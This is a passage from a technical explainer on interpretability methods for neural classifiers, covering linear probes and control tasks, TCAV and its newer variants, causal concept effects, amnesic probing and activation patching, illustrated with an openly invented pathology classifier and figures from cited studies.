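Even a probe that detects the right concept may say little about what the model has learned. In an appendix to her thesis, Schut argues that an untrained network, whose weights are still random, already encodes practically any concept. Let c(x) be a function that is high when image x shows the concept and low when it does not. The argument combines two results:

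- By the universal approximation theorem, a network with two layers can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, so some network can compute c(x) from the pixels.
- By a strong form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large enough random network contains a smaller network that approximates any given target. One can expose it by switching off the other connections.

An untrained network should therefore contain a part that computes the concept. Schut infers that there is a decoder φ, itself a neural network, that recovers the concept from the activations f(x) of a layer with an error below any chosen ε:

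|φ(f(x)) − c(x)| < ε

She says this follows from established results and doesn't claim it as her own discovery. She cites experiments in which researchers decoded concepts from untrained networks.

The last inference is somewhat loose, because the decoder receives the activations of the whole network and not of the hidden smaller one. But the conclusion does not depend on it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a layer preserves all the information in its input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it, so the probe could compute what the network had not.

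Neither argument implies that a person could find such a decoder with a hundred slides. A version of the theorem for finite data guarantees that some network can reproduce any labels on n given examples, but that network may only be memorising them. The arguments are also much weaker against a linear probe, which can do little computation of its own. Schut suggests restricting the decoder in this way and asking how easily a concept can be extracted, rather than whether it can be extracted at all. She also recommends showing that the model uses the concept, which a probe alone cannot show.

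### Comparing the probe with controls

Suppose the probe for fused glands in the tissue classifier has an accuracy of 0.88. (The classifier and all its accuracies are invented.) Half of the test slides show fused glands, so guessing would give 0.50. The gap of 0.38 shows that the activations contain information that correlates with fused glands. The pathologist needs other comparisons to find out whether the classifier learned this information, and whether it is about fused glands themselves or something that tends to occur with them.

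One check is to train the same kind of probe on the raw input, the colour values of the pixels. Some concepts are easy to detect without the model. A bluish stain, for example, is close to an average of the colour values, which a linear probe can compute, so detecting it in the activations doesn't show that the network learned it. Fused glands can appear anywhere on a slide and in many shapes, so a linear probe on the pixels should do badly. If it does well, the slides with fused glands probably differ from the others in some simple way that the pathologist has overlooked, such as brightness.

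Another comparison is an untrained copy of the network, with the same layers but random weights. Even random layers respond to edges and colours, and a fresh probe trained on their activations scores 0.71. The increase from 0.71 to 0.88 means that training made fused glands, or something that accompanies them, easier to detect from the activations. If the untrained copy had also scored 0.88, the probe's score would not have been evidence of anything the classifier had learned. Scores vary with the random weights, so it is better to average over several copies. If the developers started from a network already trained to classify everyday photographs, probing that network too would show how much of the gap came from training on tissue.

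Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to test how much a probe can achieve by memorising. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible labels. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it occurred. A probe could do well on this task only by recognising each word and remembering its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

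A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. It was about as accurate on parts of speech as the linear probe, but it could have achieved this by memorising words. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on parts of speech. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably increase selectivity.

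Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The probes may have been more accurate on the first layer only because individual words are easier to recognise there.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes, but not everyone accepts them. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions why memorising labels well should count against a probe, and recommends more complex probes because they are less likely to miss what a model has learned. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 74.5% on random labels. By that measure it was the least selective of the methods compared, but the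 researchers' other tests suggested the opposite. They doubt that success on a control task must be due to the probe alone. The objection seems right, because activations that identify a word also determine any label that depends only on the word. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) avoids the problem by testing on words that never occurred in training, so memorised labels don't help.

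Images seldom repeat as words do, but laboratories often cut one slide into hundreds of patches. The pathologist could give each slide a random label, train a probe on some patches from each slide and test it on the rest. A high score would show that the probe can recognise individual slides. She already prevents this kind of memorising in the main test by using new patients. Neither precaution helps if fused glands and some other feature also occur together in the new patients.

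She uses a look-alike probe to test whether the activations represent fused glands in particular. She runs the fused-glands probe on more slides with separate glands, collects the ones it wrongly calls fused, and checks that their glands really are separate. She then trains a new probe to tell these look-alikes from other slides with separate glands. This probe scores 0.80 on the original task, so features that do not require fused glands are enough for that accuracy. Real examples of fused glands add the remaining 0.08, which is the best evidence here that the activations represent fused glands specifically.

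A gap of 0.08 is small enough for chance to matter. If each accuracy came from a separate set of 200 test slides, the 95% margin of error for the gap would be about 0.07, so the true gap could be from 0.01 to 0.15. Testing both probes on the same slides usually narrows the margin.

The pathologist should also examine the look-alikes herself. If their glands are separate but tightly crowded, the probe may be using roughly the right feature with the wrong cutoff. If they share only dark nuclei with fused glands, the probe is probably detecting the nuclei. In either case, she can add the look-alikes to the comparison images and retrain the probe. If its accuracy then falls sharply on slides where crowding and dark nuclei don't indicate fusion, the original 0.88 came mostly from detecting something other than fused glands.

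### When a probe fails

If a probe has low accuracy on new images, the model may still represent the concept, because a different kind of probe, another layer or other examples might reveal it. In Nicolson's melanoma classifier, probes for clinical concepts were often barely better than guessing. This could be because the network ignores those features, because experts find it hard to agree on the labels, or because there were too few images.

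The simplest remedy is to collect more examples. In Crabbé and van der Schaar's tests on handwritten digits, accuracy stopped improving at about 200 examples of each kind, and they advise collecting examples until it levels off. The pathologist can also run the same procedure, with the same number of slides, on a concept that the layer almost certainly contains. If the probe cannot find that concept either, the problem is in the procedure.

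A curved boundary can reveal a concept that is spread over several clusters, as in the example of the striped animals. It needs the same controls because it is more flexible. If the probe does equally well on the untrained copy, its success probably comes from its own flexibility rather than from what the model learned.

The choice of layer can determine whether a probe finds a concept. The network from the first section scores cancer as G × S, where S is the second sign of disease. Suppose one layer contains G and S separately, and the next keeps only their product. A probe on the first of these layers detects fused glands perfectly. But on slides with fused glands and no second sign, the product is 0, just as it is when the glands are separate. A probe on the second layer therefore misses every such slide, although the network used fused glands to compute its answer. So a probe's failure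 on a late layer is no evidence that the model did not use the concept in an earlier one.

If probes fail in every layer despite good examples, and a probe on a different pathology model succeeds with the same slides, we can reasonably conclude that this classifier does not represent fused glands in a form that is easy to read. That would be a serious warning, because pathologists rely on this sign. A failed probe for the bluish stain would be only mildly reassuring, since the stain could still affect the score in a form the probe cannot detect. Recolouring the slides and checking whether the score changes is a more direct test.

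## Measuring how sensitive the output is to a concept

With a good probe, the pathologist can detect fused glands from her classifier's activations, but she still does not know whether the cancer score depends on fused glands. Kim and colleagues designed TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors") to test this. The analyst takes the concept's vector from the probe and calculates, for each image of a class, whether the class score would rise or fall if the activations moved a very small distance along that vector. The TCAV score is the share of those images for which the class score would rise.

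### From a vector to a score

As before, f turns an image x into the activations of one layer, and h turns those activations into a score for one class. This score, the logit, is the raw number that the network converts into a probability in its last step. The concept activation vector v has length 1. For one image, the sensitivity of the class score to the concept is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

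The fraction is the change in the class score divided by the length of the step, for smaller and smaller steps. The gradient ∇h(f(x)) lists how fast the score rises with each activation, and its dot product with v gives the same answer in one calculation. The software that trains networks already computes gradients of this kind, so nobody has to retrain or modify the model. The gradient usually differs from image to image, because h is more complicated than a weighted sum. The TCAV score then summarises the whole class:

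TCAV score = (images in the class with S(x) > 0) / (all images in the class)

Suppose a layer of the invented tissue classifier has two activations, the vector for fused glands is (0.6, 0.8), and the pathologist has four cancer slides.

| Slide | Gradient | Calculation | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 | 1.0 |
| B | (−1, 0.2) | 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.2 | −0.44 |
| C | (0.5, 0) | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 | 0.3 |
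| D | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.8 × (−0.1) | 0.04 |

Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Slide D counts as much as slide A, although its derivative is 25 times smaller. If A and C also had derivatives of 0.04, the score would still be 0.75. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use a measure that accounts for size, such as the average derivative (0.225 here), but they preferred the share of positive derivatives because it is easy to interpret for a whole class.

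A score of 0.75 means that on three slides out of four, a tiny step along the vector would raise the model's score for cancer by some amount, however small. It doesn't mean that fused glands raise the probability of cancer by 75%, or that they account for three-quarters of the decision. People often misread this number. A caption to Kim's interview in Quanta Magazine, which described her method as a way to ask a system "how much" a concept went into its decision, could easily lead a reader to either mistake.

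Each derivative measures how fast a class's score changes, which differs from how fast its probability changes. If a network has one cancer score and converts it into a probability p with the logistic function, the probability rises p(1 − p) times as fast as the score. When the score's derivative is 1.0, the probability's derivative is therefore 0.25 if p is 0.5, but only about 0.01 if p is 0.99. In a network with several classes, the probability of a class can even fall while its score rises, because another class's score may rise faster.

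### Random and relative vectors

Even two random sets of images yield a vector, and any vector yields a TCAV score. To guard against meaningless results, Kim and colleagues train the vector many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random comparison images each time. A vector unrelated to the class should be as likely to raise the class's score as to lower it, so its TCAV score should be about 0.5. They use a two-sided t-test to compare the gap between the average TCAV score and 0.5 with the variation between runs. They halve the significance threshold because they count two hypotheses.

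They applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used classifiers of everyday photographs. In one layer of GoogLeNet, some vectors for "dotted" gave high scores for zebras, but the test rejected them. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important concept for zebras. Other results also matched common sense, such as the importance of red for fire engines. Some showed that the networks relied on concepts few people would want them to use, such as "female" for aprons. With only 30 pictures per concept, TCAV ranked arms as the most important of the concepts tested for "dumbbell". This agreed with an earlier finding that images generated to represent dumbbells included an arm. These results are plausible, but nobody knew independently which concepts the networks had used.

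Kim and colleagues also suggest checking what a vector represents by sorting images by how closely their activations align with it. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes. The pathologist can sort her slides by the vector for fused glands in the same way. If the top slides are all blue, there is a problem with the examples she used to make the vector.

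For closely related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, they recommend a relative vector, which the analyst trains to separate examples of one concept from examples of the other instead of from random images. For stripes, the comparison set might be pictures of dots and mesh. A positive derivative then means that moving away from dots and mesh and towards stripes raises the zebra score, which could happen because dots lower it. The pathologist's vector is also relative, since her comparison slides show separate glands.

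### Captions and eye disease

To test TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. They varied how often a random word replaced the correct caption. When no captions were replaced, every picture of a cab contained the word "cab", so a network could learn to recognise the object, the word or both. When 30% were replaced, the caption was a less reliable indicator of the object.

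They then tested each network on pictures without captions. A network that had relied on the object should still be accurate, and one that had relied on the caption should do badly. For cabs, the networks stayed accurate at every noise level. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise, which suggests that networks relied more on the object when the captions were less reliable.

The TCAV scores followed the same pattern. They used vectors for the object and for the caption, and made the caption examples by shuffling all the other pixels. The score for the object was high for cabs throughout, and for cucumbers it rose with the noise. (People who saw saliency maps of these networks did little better than chance at naming the more important concept.)

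This is good evidence that TCAV can detect a large difference in what networks rely on, but Kim and colleagues rightly call their ground truth approximate. A network that stays accurate without captions can classify the picture from the object alone, but it could still use the caption when there is one. A picture of a cab with the caption "cucumber" would be a more direct test, because the network would have to favour one or the other. Objects and captions are also unusually easy to separate, since they occupy different parts of the picture.

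Kim and colleagues then applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the back of the eye. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Doctors grade the disease by looking for specific signs, such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) and laser treatment scars. For grade 4, the TCAV scores were high for the signs doctors associate with that grade and low for an irrelevant sign.

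For grade 1, the scores were high for microaneurysms, as doctors would expect, but also fairly high for another sign, abbreviated HMA in the paper, that is more common at grade 2. The model often misclassified grade 1 eyes as grade 2. The doctor who advised the researchers said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less importance for grade 1.

The case shows that a check can reveal a disagreement an expert finds worth pursuing. The high TCAV score for HMA means that more HMA would raise the model's score for grade 1, which on its own would make the model more likely to choose that grade. The TCAV score therefore does not by itself explain the model's errors. For HMA to cause over-grading, it would have to raise the model's score for grade 2 by more on the same images. Testing this requires the sizes of the derivatives for both grades, which the TCAV score leaves out.

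### Artificial images with a known answer

Nicolson and colleagues tested TCAV on Elements, their dataset of the artificial images of coloured shapes described earlier. Schut, a co-author, also covers this work in the third chapter of her thesis. Each standard image contains four shapes that vary in colour, texture, size, brightness and position. Every combination of two or three properties is a class, such as "striped triangles" or "spotted cyan triangles", so a network must distinguish all the colours, shapes and textures to be accurate. Their standard network reached 99.98% accuracy on new images, so the researchers had a good idea of what the TCAV scores should be. For "striped triangles", stripes and triangles should score high and colours should not.

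This worked when all combinations were equally common. The researchers then made a version in which only triangles could be red, and red also received a high TCAV score for "striped triangles". Yet the network recognised the class in all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle, so the researchers thought it unlikely that the network used red. They attributed the high score to entanglement, meaning that the vector for red also partly represented triangles.

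Their explanation may be correct, but we cannot tell from the network's accuracy. Every red shape in this version is a triangle, so a network could treat red as extra evidence of a triangle without making a mistake. To test this, we would have to show it a striped red square, which the dataset excludes, and see whether the score for "striped triangles" rises. Either way, when two concepts occur together in the data, we cannot tell from a high score for one of them which one the network uses.

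The tissue classifier could fail in the same way. Suppose the first activation in the earlier calculation records fused glands and the second records the blue tint. The vector (0.6, 0.8) then represents more tint than glands, because the pathologist took most of her examples from blue slides. The network from the first section whose score for cancer is the tint has a gradient of (0, 1) on every slide. Every derivative is therefore 0.8, and the TCAV score for fused glands is 1, even though fused glands don't affect the network's score for cancer.

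A concept's vector can also represent the absence of other concepts. In Elements, each shape has only one colour, and the vectors for different colours often pointed in partly opposite directions. The vector for red therefore also represented "not blue" and "not green", so a high score for red could arise partly because blue lowers the network's output for the class.

The method can also fail when a vector encodes a concept's position as well as the concept itself. Many image networks are convolutional, meaning that their layers compute the same features at each position in a grid. A vector for such a layer has separate entries for every position, so it can represent "stripes on the left" as easily as "stripes". Nicolson and colleagues trained a network with classes that depended on position, such as "striped triangles on the left". Vectors learned from stripes on the left gave high scores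 for this class, but those learned from stripes on the right often scored no differently from random vectors.

Here the scores were correct because position mattered to the class. But the examples in a concept set may share a position that nobody intended. If the pathologist's examples come from a textbook that places the fused glands in the middle of each picture, the vector may represent only fused glands in the middle.

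TCAV scores can also contradict each other from one layer to the next. For the class "solid red squares", the score for "cross" suggested a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, though probes detected shapes with over 93% accuracy in both. In a ResNet-50 trained on everyday photographs, "striped" appeared to raise the model's scores for tigers and leopards in a late layer but had no apparent effect in earlier layers. Probes for "striped" were over 96% accurate in all of these layers.

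Layers need not agree, because many networks replace negative numbers with zero between layers. Suppose a step along the vector adds 1 to some activation. An activation of 2 becomes 3, and the next layer receives the whole increase. An activation of −3 becomes −2, and the next layer receives zero both before and after. The same step therefore produces different changes in the next layer depending on the image, and no single vector in that layer can match all of them.

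Nicolson and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let f now be the function from one layer's activations to the next layer's. For a vector u in one layer and w in the next to have the same effect on every input a,

f(a + u) = f(a) + w

must hold for all a. This requires f to be a linear function plus a part that repeats exactly with every step of u, which a trained network is unlikely to learn. In experiments on ResNet-50, they could not find an exact match between two layers even when they searched for the best possible w.

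To measure how often this leads to contradictions, they took the share of layers in which a concept's score was above the average for random vectors and calculated

consistency = |2 × (share of layers − 0.5)|

This measure is 1 when all layers agree on the direction of the influence and 0 when they split evenly. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for ResNet-50, so layers usually agreed. But 23% of the values for Elements and 14% for ResNet-50 were 0.5 or lower. In those cases, at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest, which an analyst who tests only one layer would not notice.

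### Checking the vectors first

The remedies that Nicolson and colleagues recommend are mostly ways to inspect a vector before relying on its score:

- Compute vectors and scores for several layers, and be cautious where the layers disagree.
- Compare the vectors for different concepts, and check that related concepts are similar and opposite ones are not.
- For each position in the grid, calculate the length of the part of the vector that belongs to it. If some positions have much larger values than others, the vector depends on position.
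- Compare scores with those from random vectors, whose average is often close to 0.5 but need not be.

They also advise against using a layer with only linear steps between it and the output. The gradient there is the same for every image, so a single vector can only score 0 or 1.

Schut points out that entanglement can run in one direction. A vector for "sky" may respond to blue things that are not sky, while a vector for "blue" need not respond to the sky in particular. A table of similarities cannot show this, because the similarity between two vectors is the same in both directions. The pathologist should therefore also apply the vector for fused glands to slides with separate glands, some blue and some unstained, and check whether it responds more strongly to the blue ones.

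Nicolson and colleagues applied their own advice to the melanoma classifier and concluded that the TCAV scores for clinical concepts had no clear meaning. They concluded this even though irregular or atypical features had high scores for malignant lesions, as skin specialists would expect, and many of the scores agreed across layers. One reason was the low accuracy already described. Another was that, among the vectors trained against images without the feature, those for opposites, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were often the most similar to each other.

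The scores agreed with the experts, so a reader who saw only the scores would have counted them as a success. Anyone who checks a model against expert knowledge therefore has to test the vector, including with the look-alike probes described earlier, before comparing the scores with the expert's predictions.

The results for possible distractions were unclear too. Rulers seemed to push the prediction towards malignancy in one layer and away from it in another, although the accuracy of the two probes differed by less than one percentage point. The vector for dark borders mainly represented borders at the top of the picture. After the researchers randomly flipped the example images, the probes became more accurate and more of the distraction scores became significant, but the vector for dark borders still represented one side more than the others.

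### Newer versions of the score

Recent work has focused on why TCAV scores vary between repeated analyses. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) studied how the choice of random comparison examples affects the result. They tested models for images, tables, text, and images combined with text, using 10 to 300 comparison examples per vector. The variance of the vectors fell roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of comparison examples, but in most settings the variance of the TCAV score stayed about the same.

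They attribute this to images whose derivative is close to zero. If the true derivative is zero, the estimate will be slightly positive, which the score counts as 1, or slightly negative, which it counts as 0. More examples make the error smaller but do not change the chance that it is positive. Averaging over more images of the class may not help either, because they all use the same vector and many of their estimates can change sign together. The result is least stable for concepts with little influence, such as a stain that should not matter.

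*α-TCAV* replaces the yes-or-no count with a gradual one. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, first estimate how much each derivative S(x) would vary if the analyst drew new example images. Calling the standard deviation τ(x), they define one version of the new score as

average over the class of Φ(S(x) / τ(x))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Under their assumptions, each term is the probability that the derivative would be positive if the vector contained no sampling error. A derivative far above zero counts as nearly 1, one far below as nearly 0, and one close to zero as about ½.

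In the invented calculation, suppose τ is 0.2 for every slide. The four derivatives of 1.0, −0.44, 0.3 and 0.04 then contribute 1.00, 0.01, 0.93 and 0.58, and the score falls from 0.75 to 0.63. The derivative of 0.04 now counts for less than the derivative of 1.0, but only because its sign is uncertain. With a hundred times as many examples, τ would be about 0.02, slide D's derivative of 0.04 would contribute 0.98, and the score would be 0.74, almost the same as the original. α-TCAV therefore adjusts for uncertainty about the sign of an effect, but a tiny effect still counts almost in full if its sign is certain.

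The two groups disagree about how to use a limited supply of images. Wenkmann and Garreau advise people who want stable scores to divide the comparison images among several runs and average the results, as Kim and colleagues did. Schnoor and colleagues prefer to use all the images for one vector. Slide D, for example, has a true derivative of 0.04 and a τ of 0.02 when the analyst uses all the images, so a single vector gives the correct sign 98% of the time. If she divides the images among 16 runs, each run has a τ of 0.08 and gives the correct sign only 69% of the time, so the average is more stable but closer to 0.5.

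Schnoor and colleagues calculate that a suitable version of their score has the same average as the divided runs and about a third less variance. This seems a better use of the images, but their proof assumes that the errors in the vector are normally distributed and that the analyst knows their size. In practice, she has to estimate the size from the same images.

Researchers have also changed how they compute the vector. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend subtracting the average activations of the comparison images from those of the concept images. On income data, this method gave the most stable vectors for a given amount of computing time. It can also prevent an error that a probe's vector causes. In the earlier example of a layer whose two activations are G + T (fused glands plus tint) and T alone, the perfect probe's vector is about (0.71, −0.71), so a step along it adds fused glands but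 also removes tint. For the network that scores only the tint, the derivative is −0.71 on every slide and the TCAV score is 0, which wrongly suggests that fused glands lower the network's cancer score.

The difference between the averages is (1, 0) if both sets of slides have the same mix of stains. A step in that direction changes only the glands, and the derivative is correctly zero. But if more of the concept slides are blue, the difference includes the tint. Wenkmann and Garreau found that different methods gave very similar vectors in their experiments, so the choice of method may often matter less than the choice of examples.

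### What a significant score establishes

A significant TCAV score means that the share of positive derivatives differs from 0.5 by more than the choice of comparison images can easily explain, but the difference can still be small. Suppose the average score over 500 runs is 0.52 and the standard deviation between runs is 0.1. The standard error is 0.1/√500 ≈ 0.0045, so the average is more than four standard errors above 0.5. The result is highly significant, although the derivative is negative almost as often as it is positive.

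Retraining also cannot correct a bad set of concept examples, because each run uses new comparison images but normally the same concept images. If most of the slides with fused glands are blue, and few of the random slides are, the tint will affect all 500 vectors, and the scores will be consistent because every run contains the same error.

How much the pathologist can learn therefore depends on which prediction she is testing:

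- **Fused glands should raise the malignancy score.** A high score in several layers, from a vector that has passed the earlier checks, supports this. The average derivative should be well above zero too, since the TCAV score ignores size.
- **Treatment change should make fused glands count for less.** The TCAV score cannot test this. Fused glands could raise the malignancy score on every slide, treated or not, and the TCAV score would be 1 in both groups even if the effect were much smaller on treated slides. She would have to compare the average derivatives of the two groups.
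- **A bluish stain should not matter.** A score near 0.5 would not confirm this, because the stain could strongly raise the malignancy score on half the slides and lower it on the rest. A score of 1 might reflect an effect too small to change any diagnosis.

Even for fused glands, TCAV does not establish that the model uses the concept. Unlike a probe's accuracy, the derivative depends on the part of the network that produces the output, so a positive derivative shows that the malignancy score responds to a direction associated with fused glands. But a step in that direction may also change other concepts, and it may lead to activations that no real slide would produce. The step is also infinitesimal, whereas the difference between separate and fused glands is large, and the effect may level off or reverse along the way. To find out whether the model uses fused glands, the pathologist has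 to change the activations or the slide itself by a realistic amount and see what happens to the score.

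## Intervening to test whether the model uses a concept

To find out whether the model uses a concept, the pathologist has to intervene, because a probe only reads the activations and TCAV only measures the effect of a tiny change to them. She can edit the slide, or she can change the activations and run the rest of the model.

### Properties that a model encodes without needing them

Networks often encode properties that their task does not require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this with networks that read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some of the networks only on pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense could not help these networks choose an answer. The researchers then trained a probe to tell past from present in new sentences.

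For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the same type of network was trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs, with mixed tenses, the probe was right 82.9% of the time. The probe's accuracy therefore didn't show whether tense was useful to the network.

Much of the information about tense came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained on other text. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, again with almost no difference between the two kinds of training. In a simpler experiment, a network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller networks.

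A tissue classifier might likewise encode fused glands because it learned to do so in an earlier round of training on other images, or because nothing in its training removed that information.

### Editing the input

The most direct intervention is to change the concept in the input. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, a paper that Kim co-wrote, define the effect of a concept C as

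CaCE = E[h(f(x)) | do(C = 1)] − E[h(f(x)) | do(C = 0)]

Here h(f(x)) is the model's output for image x, and E is the average over images. The notation do(C = 1), which comes from Pearl, means that someone makes the concept present, as opposed to selecting images that already have it. In practice, the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. For each test image, make a copy that differs only in whether it shows the concept.
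2. Run both versions through the model.
3. Subtract the output without the concept from the output with it.
4. Average the differences.

Goyal and colleagues tried the method on pictures of a single coloured bar, which a network classified as horizontal or vertical. The concept was the bar's colour, red or green, which they could change exactly. They trained networks on several datasets in which colour and orientation were correlated to different degrees. In the table, the "simple difference" is the average output for red bars minus the average output for green bars, measured on the unedited pictures.

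| Share of red among horizontal / vertical bars | True effect of colour | Simple difference | TCAV score | Estimate from generated pairs | Estimate from edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

In the first row, changing the colour had no effect on the network's output, yet the TCAV score for colour was 0.76. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between colour and orientation. Part of the discrepancy may come from the two measures' different scales, since a TCAV score ignores the size of the derivatives. Either way, treating the TCAV score as a measure of use would have led to the wrong conclusion about this network.

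Most real concepts are harder to change than the colour of a bar. For other images, Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model with two parts. An encoder compresses an image into a short code, and a decoder builds an image from a code, a class label and a value for the concept. The analyst can generate a pair of images by giving the decoder the same random code twice, once with the concept and once without. She can also encode a real image and decode it with the concept reversed.

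The last two columns of the table show how closely these estimates matched the true effect. Estimates from generated pairs were within 0.05 of it each time, but those from edited images were typically about half the true effect, and only a tenth of it in the last row. This is possibly because the code kept some of the original colour, so the decoder did not fully change it.

A generative model can also change more than the intended concept. If most photographs of bicycles in its training data also contain cars, it may add a car whenever it adds a bicycle, and the analyst then measures the effect of both. A generator trained on the hospital's archive could add a blue tint along with the fused glands for the same reason.

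Goyal and colleagues suggest two controls. The first uses the class itself as the concept, since changing a 3 into an 8 should have a large effect on a network that reads digits. On coloured digits this effect was 0.152, out of a possible maximum of about 0.2. The second uses a dummy concept assigned at random, which should have no effect, and its estimated effect was 0.003. They warn that passing both tests does not prove an estimate right. For example, a generator that always adds tint to fused glands could pass both.

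The pathologist should therefore examine the edited slides herself and measure their colour. She should also run some slides through the generator without changing any concept. If their scores change, the generator is altering something else that the classifier responds to.

Even a perfect generator could not always isolate a concept. Fusing two glands removes the tissue between them, which also changes their outline and spacing. Goyal and colleagues assume that a concept can be changed without changing the others, but acknowledge that this may fail, for instance when two concepts exclude each other. The average can also hide opposite effects on different slides, as a TCAV score can, so looking at the individual differences also helps.

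### Erasing a concept from the activations

When nobody can edit the input cleanly, the analyst can change the activations instead. Let z be the activations of one layer and v the concept's vector, with length 1. The product v · z measures how far the image lies along the concept's direction. To erase the direction, she computes

z′ = z − (v · z)v

Now v · z′ is 0 for every image, so the component along v can't distinguish images with the concept from those without it. To add the concept, she computes z′ = z + αv, where α could be the average difference along v between images with the concept and images without. She then passes z′ to the rest of the network and compares h(z′) with h(z).

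Erasing one direction is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find the concept in another. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore repeat the step:

1. Train a linear probe for the concept.
2. Erase the directions that the probe uses from all the activations.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.
4. Continue until a probe does at most one percentage point better than always giving the most common label.
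5. Run the rest of the model and measure how much worse it does its task.

They applied this to BERT, a language model that predicts words in a sentence. In the main experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy started at about 94%. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions.

| Property erased | Directions erased | Probe accuracy beforehand | Words correct after erasure | Words correct after erasing random directions |
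|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 kinds) | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity, such as a person | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Grammatical relation (41 kinds) | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Erasing part of speech damaged BERT's performance far more than erasing random directions did, which is good evidence that BERT used it. Erasing whether a word ends a phrase did no harm, even though a probe could detect this property with 83.1% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for always giving the more common label. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had no clear relation to how much damage erasing the property did.

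Elazar and colleagues also count grammatical relations as important to BERT, but the evidence for this is weaker. Erasing 738 random directions ruined the predictions too, so we can infer little from the extra five points lost by erasing grammatical relations.

BERT may make slight use of phrase ends when it has to predict a hidden word, as it does during training, but not when it can see the word. When words were hidden, removing information about phrase ends lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for the random control.

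Erasing random directions controls for how much is erased, but not for what else the erased directions contain. A probe for part of speech may also use a word's position in the sentence. To test for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct part of speech as an additional input and retrained the final step. Accuracy rose to 97.3%, so the missing part of speech was enough to account for the loss. (The same retraining without any erasure adds three to four points.) For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the erasure had removed other useful information too.

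The procedure can also leave information behind, because it removes only what a linear probe can find. A concept that occupies several separate clusters, like the stripes in the earlier example of tigers and zebras, may remain, and later layers can then make it easy to read again. When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. Erasing it from a layer after the seventh lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points.

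If erasing the concept of fused glands from one layer leaves the cancer score unchanged, the pathologist should probe the later layers for it before she concludes that the classifier ignores it. The same information may also reach the output through another part of the network, or a normally inactive part may take over when the usual one fails.

### Effects that the intervention creates

Erasure can also produce activations that no real slide would. Suppose v · z averages 5 on slides with fused glands and 3 on slides with separate glands. Setting it to 0 doesn't turn fused glands into separate ones, because separate glands have a value of 3. It would be better to set it to 3, or to copy the value from an actual slide with separate glands. Researchers call this copying activation patching. If z_A comes from the slide that supplies the value and z_B from the slide under test, the formula is

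z_B′ = z_B + (v · z_A − v · z_B)v

The value along v is now realistic, but the activations as a whole may still be in a combination that never occurs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can make a direction appear to carry a concept when it does not. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. For an input x, its three activations are (x, 0, x), and its output is

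0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The third activation carries the number to the output. The first also contains the number but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output but is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

The vector v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the first two activations and leaves out the third. Patching along v from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. But the patch produces this output by using the difference in the first activation, which doesn't affect the output, to change the second, which is zero for every real input.

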